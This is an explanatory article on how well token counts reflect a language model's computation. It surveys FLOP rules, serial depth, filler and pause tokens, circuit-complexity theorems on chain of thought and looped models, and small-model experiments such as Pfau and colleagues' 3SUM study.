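# How well token counts measure a language model's computation: filler tokens, latent reasoning, shortened chains of thought and parallel sampling

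## What a token count records and what it leaves out

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where each token is a word or a piece of a word. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. Researchers often use its length in tokens to measure how much the model computed. This is partly reasonable, because a given model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token. But the measure can fail, because a model can write hundreds of tokens that don't contribute to the answer, and it can also do work that produces no tokens. How this happens depends on what the model computes between one token and the next.

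### How a transformer writes

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each input token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector, called a hidden state, at every position in the text. The attention part of a layer brings information from earlier positions into each position's vector, so the vector for "it" can reflect the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward part then processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output step converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from these probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass.

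The new token then joins the end of the input, and the model runs again to produce the next one, so each generated token takes one forward pass. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is the whole model, and $\oplus$ means that the new token goes on the end. $M$ receives the sequence of tokens and nothing else.

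In practice, the software stores two vectors, a key and a value, for every layer and position in the KV cache. Attention uses these vectors to read earlier positions, so the software does not have to rerun the model over the whole text for every new token. As Levy and colleagues point out, the cache holds only what a fresh run over the same tokens would compute again. It is therefore not a private memory where a model could keep results it has not written down.

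Within a pass, information also moves only from lower layers to higher ones. At layer 20, a position can draw on what layer 19 produced at earlier positions, but not on what layer 50 produced there. In a 60-layer model, if a result takes 50 layers to compute, later positions can therefore use it only in their last ten layers. If the model writes the result as a token, that token enters the next pass at the first layer, and all 60 layers can use it. According to Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, the chain of thought is the only way for a transformer to pass information from later layers back to earlier ones.

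Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. The person's memory resets every ten seconds, and between resets the person can read the board and add only one word. The person can still solve long problems by writing down an intermediate result and starting from it after the next reset.

### Total computation

Most of the arithmetic in a forward pass comes from multiplying hidden states by the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with $N$ parameters therefore performs about $2N$ floating-point operations (FLOPs) per token, the usual rule, which goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020).

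For many large models $N$ needs a qualification. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network picks a few blocks of parameters for each token and leaves the rest idle, so only the active parameters count. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. For 1,000 tokens the rule gives

$$2 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times 1{,}000 = 7.4 \times 10^{13} \text{ operations.}$$

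Anyone who put in all 671 billion would overshoot about eighteenfold.

The $2N$ rule leaves out the arithmetic that attention does to compare positions with each other, which grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* gives a fuller expression that includes this arithmetic as an extra term. That term equals $2N$ when the context is about twelve times as long as the hidden states are wide. DeepSeek-V3's hidden states have 7,168 numbers, so this would happen at around 86,000 tokens. The omission makes little difference for a chain of 1,000 tokens after a short question.

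Counting only the tokens a model writes causes a more serious error, because the rule applies to every token the model processes, including those it only reads. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) cites usage data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, in which the average request had about 5,400 tokens of prompt and 600 tokens of response. At those averages, counting only output tokens leaves out about nine tenths of the arithmetic, or less where the provider can reuse a KV cache from an earlier request.

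The amount of computation per token also varies between models. By the same rule, 1,000 tokens from a model with 3.7 billion active parameters take a tenth of the computation worked out above. The same content also breaks into different numbers of tokens in different languages. *Language-Conditioned Token and Reasoning Efficiency in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2026), a protocol for a study that has yet to report results, calls tokens "workload units, not universal compute units". Token counts are much more reliable for comparing two runs of one model than for comparing two models.

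### Serial depth

Total computation does not record the order in which steps must happen. Adding up a thousand numbers takes 999 additions, but a team of helpers could finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs, and so on. If each of a thousand lockers contains the number of the next one to open, however, helpers don't save any time, because nobody knows which locker is next until the previous one is open. Serial depth measures this kind of dependence as the length of the longest sequence of layer computations in which each needs the result of the one before.

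A model with 60 layers (DeepSeek-V3 has 61) has a serial depth of 60 in one forward pass. If it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it feeds each token back into the first layer, so the longest sequence of dependent steps can pass through the layers 1,000 times, for a depth of up to 1,000 × 60 = 60,000.

Suppose instead that the user types 1,000 dots after the question and the model answers immediately. These dots are filler tokens, meaning tokens that have no bearing on the problem. With 37 billion active parameters, the model still performs the same 7.4 × 10^13 operations to process the 1,000 extra positions. But it processes the whole prompt in a single pass. Information can move from one dot to a later one only by also moving up a layer, and the model has 60 layers, so the serial depth stays at 60.

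Each dot can give the model another position where it can work on one part of a problem while it works on other parts elsewhere. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained small models to use filler tokens in this way. They also note that the method is incompatible with reasoning in which a later step depends on the result of an earlier one, so it would not work for the lockers.

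The depth hardly grows even if the model writes the dots itself, in 1,000 separate forward passes one after another. Suppose pass 400 computes something useful in its top layer and then produces a dot. It would have produced the same dot if it had computed something else, so pass 401 starts from the same input either way and can't build on the result. Typing the same dots into the prompt would have produced the same hidden states in one pass of depth 60. However, if the point at which the model stops writing dots depends on what it has computed, that point carries a little information forward.

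Ordinary words can pass on more information than dots, but the amount per token is still limited. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, for example, one token can carry at most about 17 bits, and a token that is easy to predict from the preceding text carries almost none. The figure of 60,000 is therefore an upper limit, and the depth that matters for the answer can be far lower when a chain of thought is full of stock phrases.

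It is also not entirely clear what counts as a layer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether a normalisation step should count as its own layer, and whether an attention layer is deeper than a simple linear one. They avoid this problem by counting elementary operations along the longest path, where adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps, as with the helpers above. By this count, one forward pass of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has a depth of at most 11,662. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) make a similar count for a range of open-weight models in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. They find that depth correlates strongly with the number of layers, though a few recent designs have noticeably more depth per layer. Counting layers is enough for comparing runs of the same model.

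### What a reader can learn from the text

A chain of thought can take a lot of computation, over many sequential steps, and still be a poor account of how the model got its answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. A simple formula gives each number from all the earlier ones. A program that writes the sequence one number at a time needs the earlier numbers to compute 42, but a reader sees only the results, not the multiplications and additions that produced them. Different methods could have given the same list.

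They then vary the program. One version writes down only every second number and recomputes the missing ones whenever it needs them, so its output is about half as long but it does no less arithmetic. Another adds ten to everything it writes and subtracts ten from everything it reads, which gives 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. This version works just as well, but anyone who reads the numbers literally gets every one wrong. The example shows that tokens can be useful to the process that wrote them without meaning what they appear to mean. Whether language models do anything like this is an empirical question.

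Serial depth puts some limit on the computation a model can do without writing it down. Sheffield and colleagues measure the longest stretch of computation that passes through no readable token. For a model that reasons in ordinary text, this stretch is one forward pass, however long the reasoning runs. It gets longer if the model takes its hidden states as input in place of words, or runs its layers repeatedly. The researchers count a token as readable if the model learned to write from human-understandable material, even if later training has made the text hard to follow. They chose this definition so that developers could calculate the measure before training a model, but it means that a low value does not guarantee an intelligible chain of thought.

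### Overstating and understating

A token count *overstates* a model's useful work when it includes tokens that contribute little to the answer. The model still performs $2N$ operations for each of these tokens, but the answer would have been much the same without them. For example, a model asked for the capital of Australia may generate a dozen tokens restating the question before it answers "Canberra". Pfau and colleagues mention repeating a question back to the user as an ordinary form of filler.

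A token count *understates* the work when the model does useful computation that adds no tokens. For example, a model asked for 17 × 6 + 5 may immediately reply "107". It presumably computed 102 first in its layers, or found another way to the total, but none of that appears in the reply. This is like the person in the whiteboard story doing several sums mentally within one interval and writing down only the last.

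It can be hard to tell how much of a real chain of thought is idle. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) ran 19 open models on five mathematics and science benchmarks and found that 97 per cent of the models evaluated spent more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. They attribute this to models looping or following false trails, in which case token counts would overstate the useful computation. That is probably part of the reason, but models also get hard questions wrong more often than easy ones, and hard questions need longer reasoning anyway, so we can't tell from this figure how much of the extra text was idle.

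### Why people count tokens

Token counts are popular because they are easy to log. A customer cannot see how many operations a provider's computers performed, but receives a token count with every response. OpenAI, which develops the GPT models, reports the number of reasoning tokens separately, and its developer guide gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response.

Providers also bill by the token, including for reasoning tokens that they do not show in full. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives an example of a response that uses 348 output tokens, 312 of them for reasoning. The customer sees at most a summary of that reasoning, because Anthropic never displays the raw chain of thought, and the charge is the same if the summary is switched off. The length of the visible text is therefore an even less reliable measure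 of the computation than the billed token count.

Finally, tokens are easy to cap. OpenAI lets developers set a maximum for reasoning and answer together, and a model that reaches it while still reasoning returns no answer, though the customer still pays for the tokens. The company suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. Anthropic also has a hard cap, but it applies to each request, and an agent (a model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop) may make many requests in one task. Anthropic offers a separate token budget for agents that covers reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output across the whole loop. The model receives a running countdown of the tokens left. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes this budget as advisory.

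Elsewhere in the same documentation, Anthropic says that task budgets "cap the total work Claude can do across an agentic loop", and gives an example with a budget of 64,000 tokens. This wording equates tokens with work. But 64,000 tokens of restated questions would use up the budget just as 64,000 tokens of hard reasoning would, and anything the model works out without writing it down does not count toward the budget.

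## What proofs say about extra tokens, extra loops and written steps

The previous section argued informally that 1,000 dots help a model less than 1,000 written words do, because dots don't let one step build on another. Theorists have turned arguments like this into proofs by comparing transformers with circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys these proofs and explains that circuits are a suitable comparison because a transformer, like a circuit, does many things in parallel in a fixed number of layers.

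### Circuits and classes of problems

A circuit takes $n$ input bits and passes them through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a majority gate if more than half are. A circuit's size is its number of gates, which corresponds roughly to total computation. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, which corresponds to serial depth. Theorists ask how fast size and depth must grow as the input gets longer. They usually allow polynomial size, so the number of gates can grow no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$.

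The class TC⁰ contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits with majority gates can solve at a depth that stays fixed as the input grows. One example is parity, which asks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. The first row of gates tests in parallel whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, at least three and so on. If $t_j$ is the result of the $j$-th test, then $t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - \dots$ equals 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one, so one more row can compute the answer. Longer strings need a wider circuit, but the depth stays the same.

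Composing permutations seems to be harder. An example is tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through a list of $n$ shuffles. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) cites a 1986 result by Barrington that makes this problem "complete" for a class called NC¹, which contains TC⁰, so a constant-depth solution would give constant-depth solutions for everything in NC¹. Most theorists doubt that such solutions exist, but nobody has ruled them out.

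But the shuffles can be done partly in parallel. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one, so helpers can combine them in pairs, like the numbers in the previous section, and finish 1,024 shuffles in ten rounds. The same method works even for the lockers from that section if helpers may open all of them at once. Each helper first knows which locker comes next in the sequence, then which is two places on, then four, then eight.

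Problems like these need a depth that grows with the logarithm of $n$. The class TC^d allows a depth that grows as $(\log n)^d$, and NC is the union of these classes. NC contains the problems that many processors can solve very quickly in parallel. P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, contains NC and probably some problems outside it. One likely example is Horn-clause satisfiability, which asks whether a set of facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C" leads to a contradiction. Each new fact may trigger another rule, and nobody knows a way to avoid working through long sequences of rules.

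### One forward pass, with and without filler

A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC⁰. The proof assumes that each number inside the model has about $\log n$ bits, enough to store a position in a text of $n$ tokens. A layer multiplies, divides and adds up to $n$ such numbers at once, and constant-depth circuits with majority gates can do all of these operations. Stacking 60 such circuits multiplies the depth by 60, but the depth still doesn't grow with $n$. So if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, no such model can track the ball through arbitrarily many shuffles in one forward pass.

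Filler tokens do not change this. If a user adds $n^2$ dots to the prompt, the circuit that imitates the model gets wider, but its size stays polynomial and its depth stays the same. Pfau and colleagues made this argument in 2024 and left open whether transformers with polynomially many filler tokens could solve everything in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that they can, so these transformers solve exactly the problems in TC⁰.

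Their proof uses filler positions in a way that Pfau and colleagues had already described. If a question concerns combinations of $k$ items from a list of $n$, the model can assign one filler position to each combination, about $n^k$ in total, and check them all at once. This is known as the quantifier-depth argument because logicians express such questions with quantifiers ("there is an $i$ such that for every $j$ ...").

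Pfau and colleagues' example is 3SUM. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the question is whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. For example, 75, 22 and 13 qualify, because the first digits add up to 10 and so do the second digits. With 12 items, the general method needs $12^3 = 1{,}728$ filler positions, one for each choice of $(i, j, k)$. It works as follows:

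1. Each position looks up its three items and records whether they are distinct and add up to zero.
2. Each position then averages the records of the 12 positions that share its $i$ and $j$. If even one of them found a match, the average is at least 1/12, so comparing it with 1/24 settles whether a suitable $k$ exists.
3. The next layer does the same for $j$, and the one after that for $i$.

More items require more positions but no more layers. A "for every" question works the same way with a threshold of 23/24, and a majority question with a threshold of 1/2. The construction covers all of TC⁰, including majority gates, because attention is good at taking averages.

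A model that uses the structure of 3SUM needs far fewer positions. The order of the three items doesn't matter, so there are only 220 different triples. Giving each filler position a pair of items instead reduces the number to 66. In one layer the model adds up the pair at each position, and in the next it searches the list for a third item that would complete the sum. Pfau and colleagues trained small models to use filler tokens on a version of this problem.

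They also give what they call a heuristic argument for why three items might be too many without filler. One layer of attention compares positions two at a time, while 3SUM involves triples. But they also cite a theoretical estimate that a model with 10 million parameters could solve 3SUM for up to 10,000 items without filler, though they consider it unrealistic given how models learn.

The number of filler tokens needed also grows quickly. Checking a condition on three items from a list of 1,000 takes a billion positions by the general method, while Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example of a real model's maximum input. A few hundred dots are enough only for small cases or problems with a shortcut.

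### Whether filler tokens are ever necessary

The TC⁰ result shows that padded transformers can solve every problem in the class, but it doesn't rule out that transformers without padding can too. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) rules this out under one set of assumptions. Its pause tokens are blank tokens added to the input, so the theorem covers any filler.

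The main assumption is constant precision, which means that each of the model's numbers has the same number of bits however long the input is. Such a model can't count very far, and it is limited to AC⁰, a class smaller than TC⁰ because its circuits have no majority gates. London and Kanade prove that with polynomially many pause tokens the model can compute everything in AC⁰. They give each gate and each wire of the circuit its own pause token, and two transformer layers then simulate one layer of gates. Without pause tokens, a circuit whose size grows as some fixed power of $n$ can simulate the model. AC⁰ contains functions that need larger circuits, so the model can't compute those functions without pause tokens.

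This proof doesn't depend on any unproved conjecture, but it assumes that the width of the hidden states grows with $\log n$, that numbers that get too large stay at the maximum value, and that the model may have entirely different parameters for each input length. If one simple procedure must generate the models for all lengths, London and Kanade show a gain only for a fixed number of layers, and only with a "quasi-polynomial" number of pause tokens, such as $2^{(\log_2 n)^2}$. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is about $10^{30}$ pause tokens.

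London and Kanade also find that, with $\log n$ bits of precision, models with pause tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰, but they can't prove that a model without pause tokens is weaker. A proof would have to show that some problem in TC⁰ needs large circuits, and theorists have been unable to settle questions like that for decades. Real models use a fixed number of bits, but their inputs also have a maximum length, so it isn't obvious which assumption about precision describes them better.

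London and Kanade also prove a limit on pause tokens, again without relying on a conjecture. At constant precision, for any number of layers, a model with some larger number of layers can compute functions that the smaller model can't, even if the smaller model gets any polynomial number of pause tokens. So extra tokens can make up for a lack of width, but not always for a lack of layers.

### Adding loops

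A looped model runs some of its layers several times within one forward pass, which adds depth without adding parameters or writing out intermediate steps. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that transformers with polynomial padding and about $(\log n)^d$ loops can solve exactly the problems in TC^d. As $d$ increases, these models cover all of NC.

One direction of the proof is simple. Each loop adds a fixed amount of depth, so $(\log n)^d$ loops add up to the depth that TC^d allows. For the other direction, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a model can compute a description of the circuit it needs, using its padding positions as storage, and then evaluate that circuit level by level as it loops.

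The model needs few loops because logarithms grow slowly. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20. In the cup problem, each loop could carry out one round of pairing, so 1,024 shuffles would take about ten loops. These loops add no written tokens, yet if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, they let the model solve a problem that no amount of filler would let it solve at every length.

### Writing the steps down

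A chain of thought goes further than padding and loops, provided it is long enough. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, measure its power by the number of written tokens $t(n)$ that the model may use on an input of length $n$. Their central result is

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$$

The left side stands for the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the right side for those that a transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written tokens. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. In the proof, each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To recover the symbol at a given position on the tape, the transformer uses attention to find the latest token that records a write there.

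Polynomially many written tokens are therefore enough for every problem in P. They aren't enough for any problem outside P, because an ordinary computer can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time. So transformers with polynomially long chains of thought can solve exactly the problems in P.

The length of the chain makes a large difference. A chain that grows only as $\log n$, roughly ten tokens for an input of 1,000, helps the model little, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not find a concrete problem where it would help. With one written token per input token, the model can solve the cup problem by writing down the arrangement of the cups after each shuffle. With about $n^2$ tokens, it can tell whether a route exists between two points in a network. These constructions need small changes to the standard transformer, such as a more flexible normalisation step and attention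 that excludes the current position.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) contains a similar theorem for constant precision, in which a transformer that writes $T$ tokens can imitate any circuit with $T$ gates. In the paper's experiments, models trained to compose permutations without a chain of thought were usually about 20 per cent accurate, no better than guessing among five options.

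### Many branches in one vector

In these proofs, each step of the chain is a single token, and a token can name only one thing. A continuous thought is a hidden-state vector that the model feeds back as its next input in place of a written token. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) proves that one such vector can hold many branches of a search at once.

Their problem is graph reachability. The model reads a list of one-way connections between points, then a starting point and two candidate destinations, and has to say which of the two it can reach. Suppose that A leads to B and C, B leads to D, and C leads to E. A written chain that names one point at a time has to choose between B and C, and may have to come back if the choice was wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' construction, the model keeps both. If $V_c$ is the set of points within $c$ steps of the start and $u_v$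 is the vector for point $v$, the continuous thought after $c$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}} \sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

The first thought in the example is the sum of the vectors for A, B and C, divided by $\sqrt{3}$. The second also includes D and E.

Two layers are enough to compute each thought from the previous one. The first layer gathers the start and end of each connection into one position. The second layer lets the current thought attend to every connection that starts at a point it already contains, and adds the end points of those connections to the thought. A feed-forward step then removes noise and gives all the points equal weight. At the end, the model determines which of the two candidates is present in the vector.

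The number of thoughts needed is $D$, the graph's diameter, which is the greatest number of steps between any two connected points. The best known method for a constant-depth transformer with written tokens takes on the order of $n^2$ steps for $n$ points. For a network of 1,000 points and diameter 10, ten thoughts are enough, while the written method is guaranteed to work with on the order of a million tokens. Zhu and colleagues do not prove that written chains must be this long, and list such a proof as future work, so a much shorter written method may exist.

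The construction also needs very large vectors. Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction at right angles to all the others, so a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would need vectors with at least 150,000 numbers, compared with 7,168 in DeepSeek-V3. Zhu and colleagues suggest that using directions only nearly at right angles would allow smaller vectors, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

They also trained a two-layer model with continuous thoughts on problems of three or four steps. It was almost always right, while a 12-layer model with a written chain of thought was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In the first step, the trained model paid far more attention to connections from points it had reached than to others, as in the theorem's construction. By the fourth step, it mostly attended to connections on the correct route. It seems to have narrowed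 its search as it went, whereas the construction gives every branch equal weight throughout.

### From growing inputs to a real model

All these theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. A result about constant depth means that any particular model must fail beyond some length, but that length may be long. London and Kanade cite an earlier proof that a number of layers proportional to $\log n$ is enough for a family of problems that includes the cup problem. If each round of pairing took two layers, a 60-layer model would have room for 30 rounds, which could handle $2^{30}$ shuffles, or about a billion, far more than would fit in its input. So the proofs don't rule out that a large model could solve every cup problem it is ever given without writing anything down.

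The theorems also depend on details of the model. Kolaitis and Sengupta warn that the treatment of normalisation layers can change the results drastically. London and Kanade's proof assumes that numbers too large for the range stay at its maximum. If they instead wrap around to the bottom of the range, the match with AC⁰ no longer holds.

### From what a model could compute to what it can learn

Most of these proofs show that suitable parameters exist, not that training would find them. When London and Kanade trained two-layer models on parity with only the final answer as a training signal, the models did no better than chance at any length, with or without pause tokens. The models with pause tokens learned the task only when the researchers also trained each pause token to give the result of one of the tests $t_j$ described above.

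Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that a model can be trained to solve a harder version of parity with a chain of thought, and then learn to do without the chain. In this version, only $k$ of the $n$ bits count, and the model has to discover which ones. Earlier work had shown that the usual gradient-based training methods learn essentially nothing on this task from a polynomial number of examples with only final answers. The task becomes easy if the examples include a chain of thought.

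For $k = 16$, the chain has 15 tokens. The first eight give the parities of pairs of relevant bits, the next four combine these into groups of four, two more cover groups of eight, and the last is the answer. In the first stage of training, the model sees the whole chain and its first layer learns to compute the pairs. The researchers then replace the eight pair results with zeros, so the second layer has to build on what the first computed internally. Two more stages remove the results for groups of four and of eight. After $\log_2 16 = 4$ stages, only zeros remain in place of the intermediate results, and the model produces the answer in a single pass through four layers.

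Each bit is +1 or −1, and each layer averages the two bits it has to multiply. The average is 0 if they differ and +1 or −1 if they agree, and a fixed function turns this into their product. Huang and colleagues prove that with slightly more than $n^2$ examples per stage, training almost certainly finds the right pairs. In an experiment with 30 bits, 16 of which affected the answer, the error jumped each time the researchers blanked out part of the chain, then fell back to nearly zero. The final model was right on every validation example.

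This model writes no reasoning, but it still processes 15 blank positions where the chain used to be, so its total computation hardly falls. It does take fewer serial steps, because four layers in one pass replace a chain written one token at a time.

The proof also assumes a lot of help for the model. Huang and colleagues fix in advance which layer handles which level of the calculation, restrict attention to match that assignment, and train only the attention weights. They acknowledge that ordinary reasoning tasks lack a ready-made structure for dividing training into stages. Parity also suits the method because its parts can be combined in pairs, which lets a long chain be compressed into a few layers. If P is larger than NC, some chains of thought can't be compressed this way, however the model is trained.

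## Small models trained to compute across meaningless tokens

Huang and colleagues' parity model learned to calculate across blank positions, but only because the researchers had decided beforehand what each layer should do. Pfau and colleagues asked whether a standard transformer can learn to use filler tokens through ordinary next-token training. Earlier tests had found that filler didn't help commercial models such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5. Transformers may be unable to learn to use filler, but it's also possible that these models had never seen suitable training text, or that the test questions didn't involve work that could be done in parallel. So Pfau and colleagues trained small models from scratch on two puzzles in which extra positions should help.

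### Three kinds of training text

The main puzzle is 3SUM from the previous section, where three items have to add up to zero in every digit, ignoring tens. In one of their examples, the list is A = 15, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, and the answer is "True" because of B, C and D. The training text between the list and the answer could take three forms:

| Form | Text between list and answer |
|---|---|
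| Parallelisable chain of thought | AB 80, AC 37, AD 28, BC 97, BD 88, CD B |
| Filler | a dot in place of each token of that chain |
| Instance-adaptive chain of thought | A B C 15 75 22 2, B C D 75 22 13 0 |

The parallelisable chain adds up every pair in a fixed order. The last pair, C and D, sums to 35. Adding B would give zero, so its entry shows the letter B instead of the sum. No entry depends on an earlier one. The fifth, for example, always covers B and D, whatever the first four contain.

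The instance-adaptive chain is closer to what a person might do. It lists only the triples whose first digits add up to zero. A, B and C pass this test, so the chain copies out their values and adds up their second digits. The sum is 2, so this triple fails. The chain then does the same for B, C and D and gets 0. Because it adds up second digits only for triples that pass the first test, its layout changes from one list to the next.

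### Accuracy with and without dots

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters, based on the design of Llama, Meta's family of open models. Half of its 10 million training examples contained the parallelisable chain of thought and half contained dots. They then tested the model on examples with dots. For comparison, they trained other models on lists followed directly by the answer, using 25 passes through the data instead of five.

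With six items of three digits each, the model could learn the task with or without dots. The gap in accuracy widened as the lists grew, and at 12 items the model scored 100 per cent with dots and 66 per cent without, a score Pfau and colleagues describe as near-random. With only eight items, a gap appeared once each item had six digits.

These results come from a four-layer model, and a deeper one might handle 12 items without any filler. Pfau and colleagues expect that adding whole numbers is too simple to show a benefit from filler in large models.

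In the second puzzle, 2SUM-Transform, the model has to count the pairs in a list that add up to zero. A transformer can do this in a single pass, so Pfau and colleagues disguised the list by shifting each digit by a random amount. There are ten possible sets of shifts, and a token after the list identifies the one used. Each position can attend only to earlier ones, so the model can't decode the items as it reads them and needs more positions after that token. The filler is the disguised list again with a dot after each item, which is much like repeating the question before answering.

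The best of five runs with this filler reached 93.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.7 per cent for the best run without intermediate text and 95.1 per cent for the best with a written chain of thought. Always giving the most common answer would score 63 per cent. Filler therefore provided about nine tenths of the benefit of a written chain, although accuracy varied considerably from run to run.

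### What the model can do at each dot

The model can use the dots to carry out the pairwise method from the previous section. For example, the dot assigned to C and D first holds their sum, 35, and one layer later the model finds that B completes it. At the position where the answer is due, the model reads all the dots and produces "True" if any of them holds a match.

To check whether the dots contributed to the answer, they took a model trained on 14 items with 184 dots, froze everything except its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98 per cent with about 110 of them, or 60 per cent. This fits the method above, because 14 items form 91 pairs and 184 dots gave the model about two for each pair.

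To check whether the retrained layer was doing the computation itself, with the dots as extra room, Pfau and colleagues repeated the test on a model trained on ten items of one digit each, a task the network can solve without filler. This model reached 100 per cent accuracy with 2 per cent of the dots, the smallest share they tried. So the first model's answers probably did depend on something it had computed at the dots. The test doesn't show what that was, and a different parallel method might give a similar curve.

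### Why dots alone teach so little

Models trained only on examples with dots did not learn to use them. With 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71 per cent in all three runs, the same as without filler. In a written chain, every entry is a training target, so a model that gives 96 instead of 97 for B and C is corrected at that entry. With dots, the correct next token is usually another dot, and the only information about the sums comes from the final "True" or "False".

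Mixed training seems to avoid this problem. The model learns from the written chains which sum to compute at each position, and can then compute the same sums when dots fill those positions. London and Kanade's parity models had a similar problem, and learned only when each pause token had its own target.

Training on written chains helps a model learn to use dots only if the chains are parallelisable. In an instance-adaptive chain, the task at each position depends on what the model has already written. If the earlier tokens are all dots, the model can't read from them which triple to check next. When Pfau and colleagues trained on instance-adaptive chains instead of parallelisable ones, the model failed to transfer what it had learned to dots in eight of nine runs. In the remaining run, on lists of ten items, it scored above 95 per cent, but it still scored 93 per cent with a tenth of the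 dots, so it made little use of them.

### The prediction for large models

From this, Pfau and colleagues concluded that large language models would come to use filler tokens if natural language contained problems that a model can solve in parallel, and if training text demonstrated parallelisable solutions as well as the instance-adaptive reasoning that people usually write down. In 2024 they thought existing models were unlikely to benefit from them.

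Some large models now gain from filler without special training, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026). *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested when this ability appears, using versions of OLMo-2 13B, an open model, saved at different points in its training. On a set of science questions, filler began to help slightly only in the middle to late part of the second stage of pretraining, after a first stage of about 5 trillion tokens. Models may therefore learn to use filler from ordinary text, as the 3SUM models did from parallelisable chains of thought, though this result doesn't show which text matters.

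### Pause tokens from the start of training

A more direct approach is to train a general language model with blank tokens. Goyal, Ji and colleagues did this in *Think before you speak* (2023), using pause tokens that the model learns to receive before it answers. They trained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with pauses at a random 10 per cent of positions. They never trained the models to predict a pause, so the pauses served only as extra positions. When fine-tuning on each task, they added 10 or 50 pauses after the question and ignored the model's output until the last pause.

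The larger model improved on eight of nine tasks. Its exact-match score rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage, and by 8 points on CommonSenseQA. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5 to 8.5 per cent. These figures use whichever of the two pause counts worked better for each task, which slightly favours pauses. The gain on GSM8K came with 10 pauses and disappeared with 50.

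When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only at fine-tuning, performance improved on about five tasks, by smaller amounts, and got worse on GSM8K. Adding dots to a model trained without pauses did nothing. The researchers suspect that standard pretraining teaches a model to finish its computation quickly, and that this is hard to change later.

The researchers had expected the smaller model to benefit more because it has less capacity. It improved on only six tasks, possibly because a model needs enough parameters to do different things at different pauses.

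These models learned to use pauses without any parallelisable chains, while the 3SUM models couldn't, probably mainly because the tasks differ. In 3SUM, a pair sum is useless until the model can also search for the third item, so learning half of the method brings little reward. When a model predicts ordinary text, even a slightly better summary of the preceding passage can help, so it can learn to use the extra positions gradually.

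### Pauses added to a finished model

Pretraining with pauses takes a lot of compute, so adding them to an existing model would be more practical. In *Catch Your Breath*, Galashov, Jones and colleagues (2025) succeeded in doing this by fine-tuning Gemma models of 2 and 4 billion parameters. They placed one to three pauses after every token in both the question and the answer, whereas Goyal and colleagues had inserted pauses at random during pretraining. They also gave the first, second and third pauses separate identities. They think these changes may explain why fine-tuning worked without pretraining on pauses.

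They also tried letting the model control how many pauses it used. At each step it could either produce a "don't know" output and use the next pause, or commit to its next word. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K was 47.6 per cent without pauses, 53.2 per cent with three ordinary pauses per token, and 53.9 per cent when it controlled the number. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the corresponding scores were 49.2, 52.7 and 54.0 per cent.

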